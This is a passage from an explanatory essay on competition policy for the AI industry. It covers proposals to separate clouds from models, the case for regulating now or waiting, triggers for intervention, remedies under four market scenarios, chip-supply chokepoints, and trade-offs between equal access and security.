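Narechania and Sitaraman would separate clouds from models. They would not, for now, separate clouds from chips, because integrating those may have benefits. Google could keep its cloud and its TPUs but would have to divest Gemini. This would stop it from favouring Gemini in its cloud, but might also weaken one of the few companies able to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic.

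### Regulate now or do nothing yet?

Narechania and Sitaraman would combine these remedies under the body of law that governs railways, telephone networks and electricity, which sometimes also lets regulators set prices. They argue that AI's models change quickly but its industrial structure doesn't, so the likely harms can already be foreseen. Rules made in advance can prevent those harms, whereas an antitrust case starts after the damage is done. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, because they expect the companies to gain political power while governments wait.

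Two years later, Narechania and Sitaraman's claim about stability looks right for chips and cloud computing, where the leaders are the same and their shares have changed little. It looks much weaker for models, where Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Open-weight models, which Narechania and Sitaraman expected to fall behind those of integrated companies, now process most of the tokens on some marketplaces.

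Goldstein and Salib say that even if AI were a natural monopoly, the best policy might be "nothing, at least for now". A utility regulator has to decide what counts as a good product, and in AI even the leading experts disagree about which research will work. They would rather let many companies make large bets and see which succeed. They also cite a textbook's warning that regulation tends to outlast the monopoly it was meant for, as happened when lorries began to compete with railways.

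Their other argument concerns the reward for innovation. In *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed that companies pay for research because a successful one earns monopoly profits until somebody makes a better product. In a simple version, an innovation is worth

V = π / (r + x),

where π is the yearly profit, r is the interest rate and x is the rate at which rivals replace the product. With a profit of $3 billion a year and interest of 10 per cent, a model that lasts a year on average (x = 1) is worth $2.7 billion. If it lasts four months (x = 3), it is worth just under $1 billion, so a developer wouldn't spend $1 billion on it. A price cap would reduce π and could have the same effect.

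Goldstein and Salib think today's market may be close to a "sweet spot", with about four companies earning enough at the frontier to pay for research and followers close enough to take those profits away soon. The 1992 model has no sweet spot, because more market power brings more research. The idea comes from a 2005 paper by Aghion, Howitt and three co-authors, which found that competition encourages innovation most when companies are level. The leading AI developers are nearly level, so on that reasoning more competition between them could speed up research.

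Weak enforcement can also discourage investment. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) examines what happened after the US Department of Justice closed several antitrust field offices in 2013. In the affected areas, venture investment in a start-up in a more concentrated industry fell by 22.1 per cent, or about $1.2 million. Investors may have feared that dominant companies could more easily drive out newcomers. The result supports enforcing existing law, but provides little evidence on whether to set prices.

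Most of Narechania and Sitaraman's remedies aim to increase competition, and Goldstein and Salib accept that such remedies fit their own analysis. The two sides disagree most about controlling prices and quality, and about how long it is safe to wait.

### Acting early or late

The OECD says early action may hamper innovation, but late action may come after the leaders are entrenched. This table gives an example of the loss to society in each case.

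| | Market would have stayed open | Market would have closed |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | 2 | 3 |
| Act late | 0 | 10 |

If the market has a probability p of closing, acting early is better when

2(1 − p) + 3p < 10p,

which means p is above 2/9, or about 22 per cent. If late remedies worked better, so that the loss in the bottom right was 5, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. It also depends on the remedy. If acting early costs 0.2 instead of 2, as it might with portability, it is worthwhile even at a 3 per cent risk. At a cost of 6, which could be true of separation, the risk has to exceed 67 per cent.

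Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, give the most careful argument for waiting. In their model, many small companies enter a new industry, a few become large by chance, and most of the others leave. When large companies are far more productive than small ones, a small company enters mainly for the chance of becoming large. In that case, the government can influence entry today by promising to support small companies later if the industry becomes too concentrated, so it doesn't need an early subsidy.

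They compare company sizes in 155 digital and AI industries. In the median industry, a large company is 40 times the size of a small one, compared with 33 times in the American car industry at its peak. They conclude that most of these industries need less early help than car makers did. The difference between 40 and 33 is modest, though, and the data cover venture-backed companies in much broader categories than frontier models.

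Beraja and Buera's main model also assumes that a small company's chance of a breakthrough stays the same however far ahead the leaders are. If AI-assisted research reduced that chance, a late subsidy might not save any small companies. They add that the promise of a later subsidy has to be believable. A government that can't commit to one should also give some support early, because the subsidy needed later may be so large that the government backs out.

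### What should trigger action?

A government could make its promise more believable by writing the triggers into law. The Digital Markets Act partly works this way, since it presumes that a platform is a gatekeeper once it passes set thresholds for users and financial size. The recent figures in the table come from the OECD, Epoch AI and Ramp, while the triggers are only examples of what a legislature might choose.

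| Sign | Recent figure | Possible trigger | Remedy to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers offering the best model at some price | Eight, up from two | Three or fewer for a year | Equal access to models |
| Lag of open-weight models | About four months | More than a year | Public computing |
| Quality-adjusted prices | Down nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026 | No fall for a year while chips get cheaper | Equal access, then price rules |
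| Business customers leaving OpenAI or Anthropic | About 4% a month | Under 1% a month although rivals are better or cheaper | Stronger portability rules |
| Unused reserved chips | No public figure | Chips stay idle while other developers can't get any | Limits on capacity deals |
| Time a developer uses its best model before selling it | No public figure | More than a year | Inspection, then equal access or separation |

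No single sign is enough to show that a lead is entrenched. Customers may stay with a company because it serves them well, and a safety problem may delay a release. The two missing figures, on reserved chips and unreleased models, matter most because both could let a lead grow before prices or market shares change. Governments could require developers to report them confidentially now, at little cost.

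### Which remedies suit which future?

The right remedy also depends on how the market develops. Gahntz, who advises the Economic Democracy Fund and is a fellow at Mozilla, names the winners in four possible futures. The remedies in the last column follow from where power would lie in each future.

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Cost of building them | Who gains | Most useful remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
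| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application makers and owners of distribution | Equal access to phones and office software |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of data centres and chips | Review of capacity deals, public computing, equal access to clouds |
| Specialized Frontiers | No, in specialist fields | Low | Companies with data from a particular industry | Data portability, merger review in each field |
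| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers and the largest technology companies | Equal access to models, separation, perhaps price rules |

According to Gahntz, only Big AI would justify the frontier developers' current valuations. It is also the only one of the four scenarios with a strong case for utility regulation. In Generic AI, price controls on models would be pointless, and a public supercomputer for training them would waste money.

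Governments can act before they know which future is coming. Gahntz recommends several policies for all or most of the possible scenarios: interoperability, easier switching between clouds, public purchasing that supports alternatives, and conditions on public money for AI. Chip and computing companies win in every scenario.

Competition law has the least power over some of these suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, calculates the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, for each layer of the industry. The index is about 1,150 for the use of models and 1,410 for cloud computing, but 4,174 for memory chips and 8,100 for chip packaging. For the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, it is 10,000, a complete monopoly. American agencies presume that a merger is harmful above 1,800. But there is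 no merger to block when one company already makes all the machines, and that company may be in another country.

Governments can instead subsidize new suppliers, though the money may go to the dominant ones. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry. The officials managing the program aimed for at least two large clusters of advanced chip factories but did not commit to having different companies run them.

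### When openness conflicts with security

An equal-access rule could force a developer to sell a dangerous model to everyone. It might have prevented Anthropic's limited first release of Claude Mythos Preview. It could also make distillation easier, if a developer had to keep serving a rival it suspected of training on its model's answers. A better rule would let developers restrict access to a model for security reasons if they met tests like Besanson's, such as giving access to competitors with a comparable need. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest licensing users of clouds or models where misuse is a concern, but acknowledge that the paperwork could keep newcomers out.

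Releasing a model's weights is a bigger step, because nobody can take them back. A developer can close the account of a customer who plans a cyberattack, but can't disable a downloaded copy, and whoever has that copy may be able to train away its safeguards. Governments that fund open-weight models could limit this risk by testing them first and releasing only those that add little to what people can already download. These models would still put downward pressure on prices, but they wouldn't compete with the leaders' most advanced models.

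A closed market also has security risks. Customers of a single supplier are all exposed to its flaws, and a failure at one large cloud company could stop many AI services at once. Portability and open-weight models would let those customers switch to an alternative.

Access also depends on governments. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the Belgian commentator Jo Caudron writes that the US government cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models on 12 June 2026. If this is right, a European equal-access law would have been little help, because Anthropic would have had to obey its own government. But Europeans could have kept using any open-weight models they had already downloaded.
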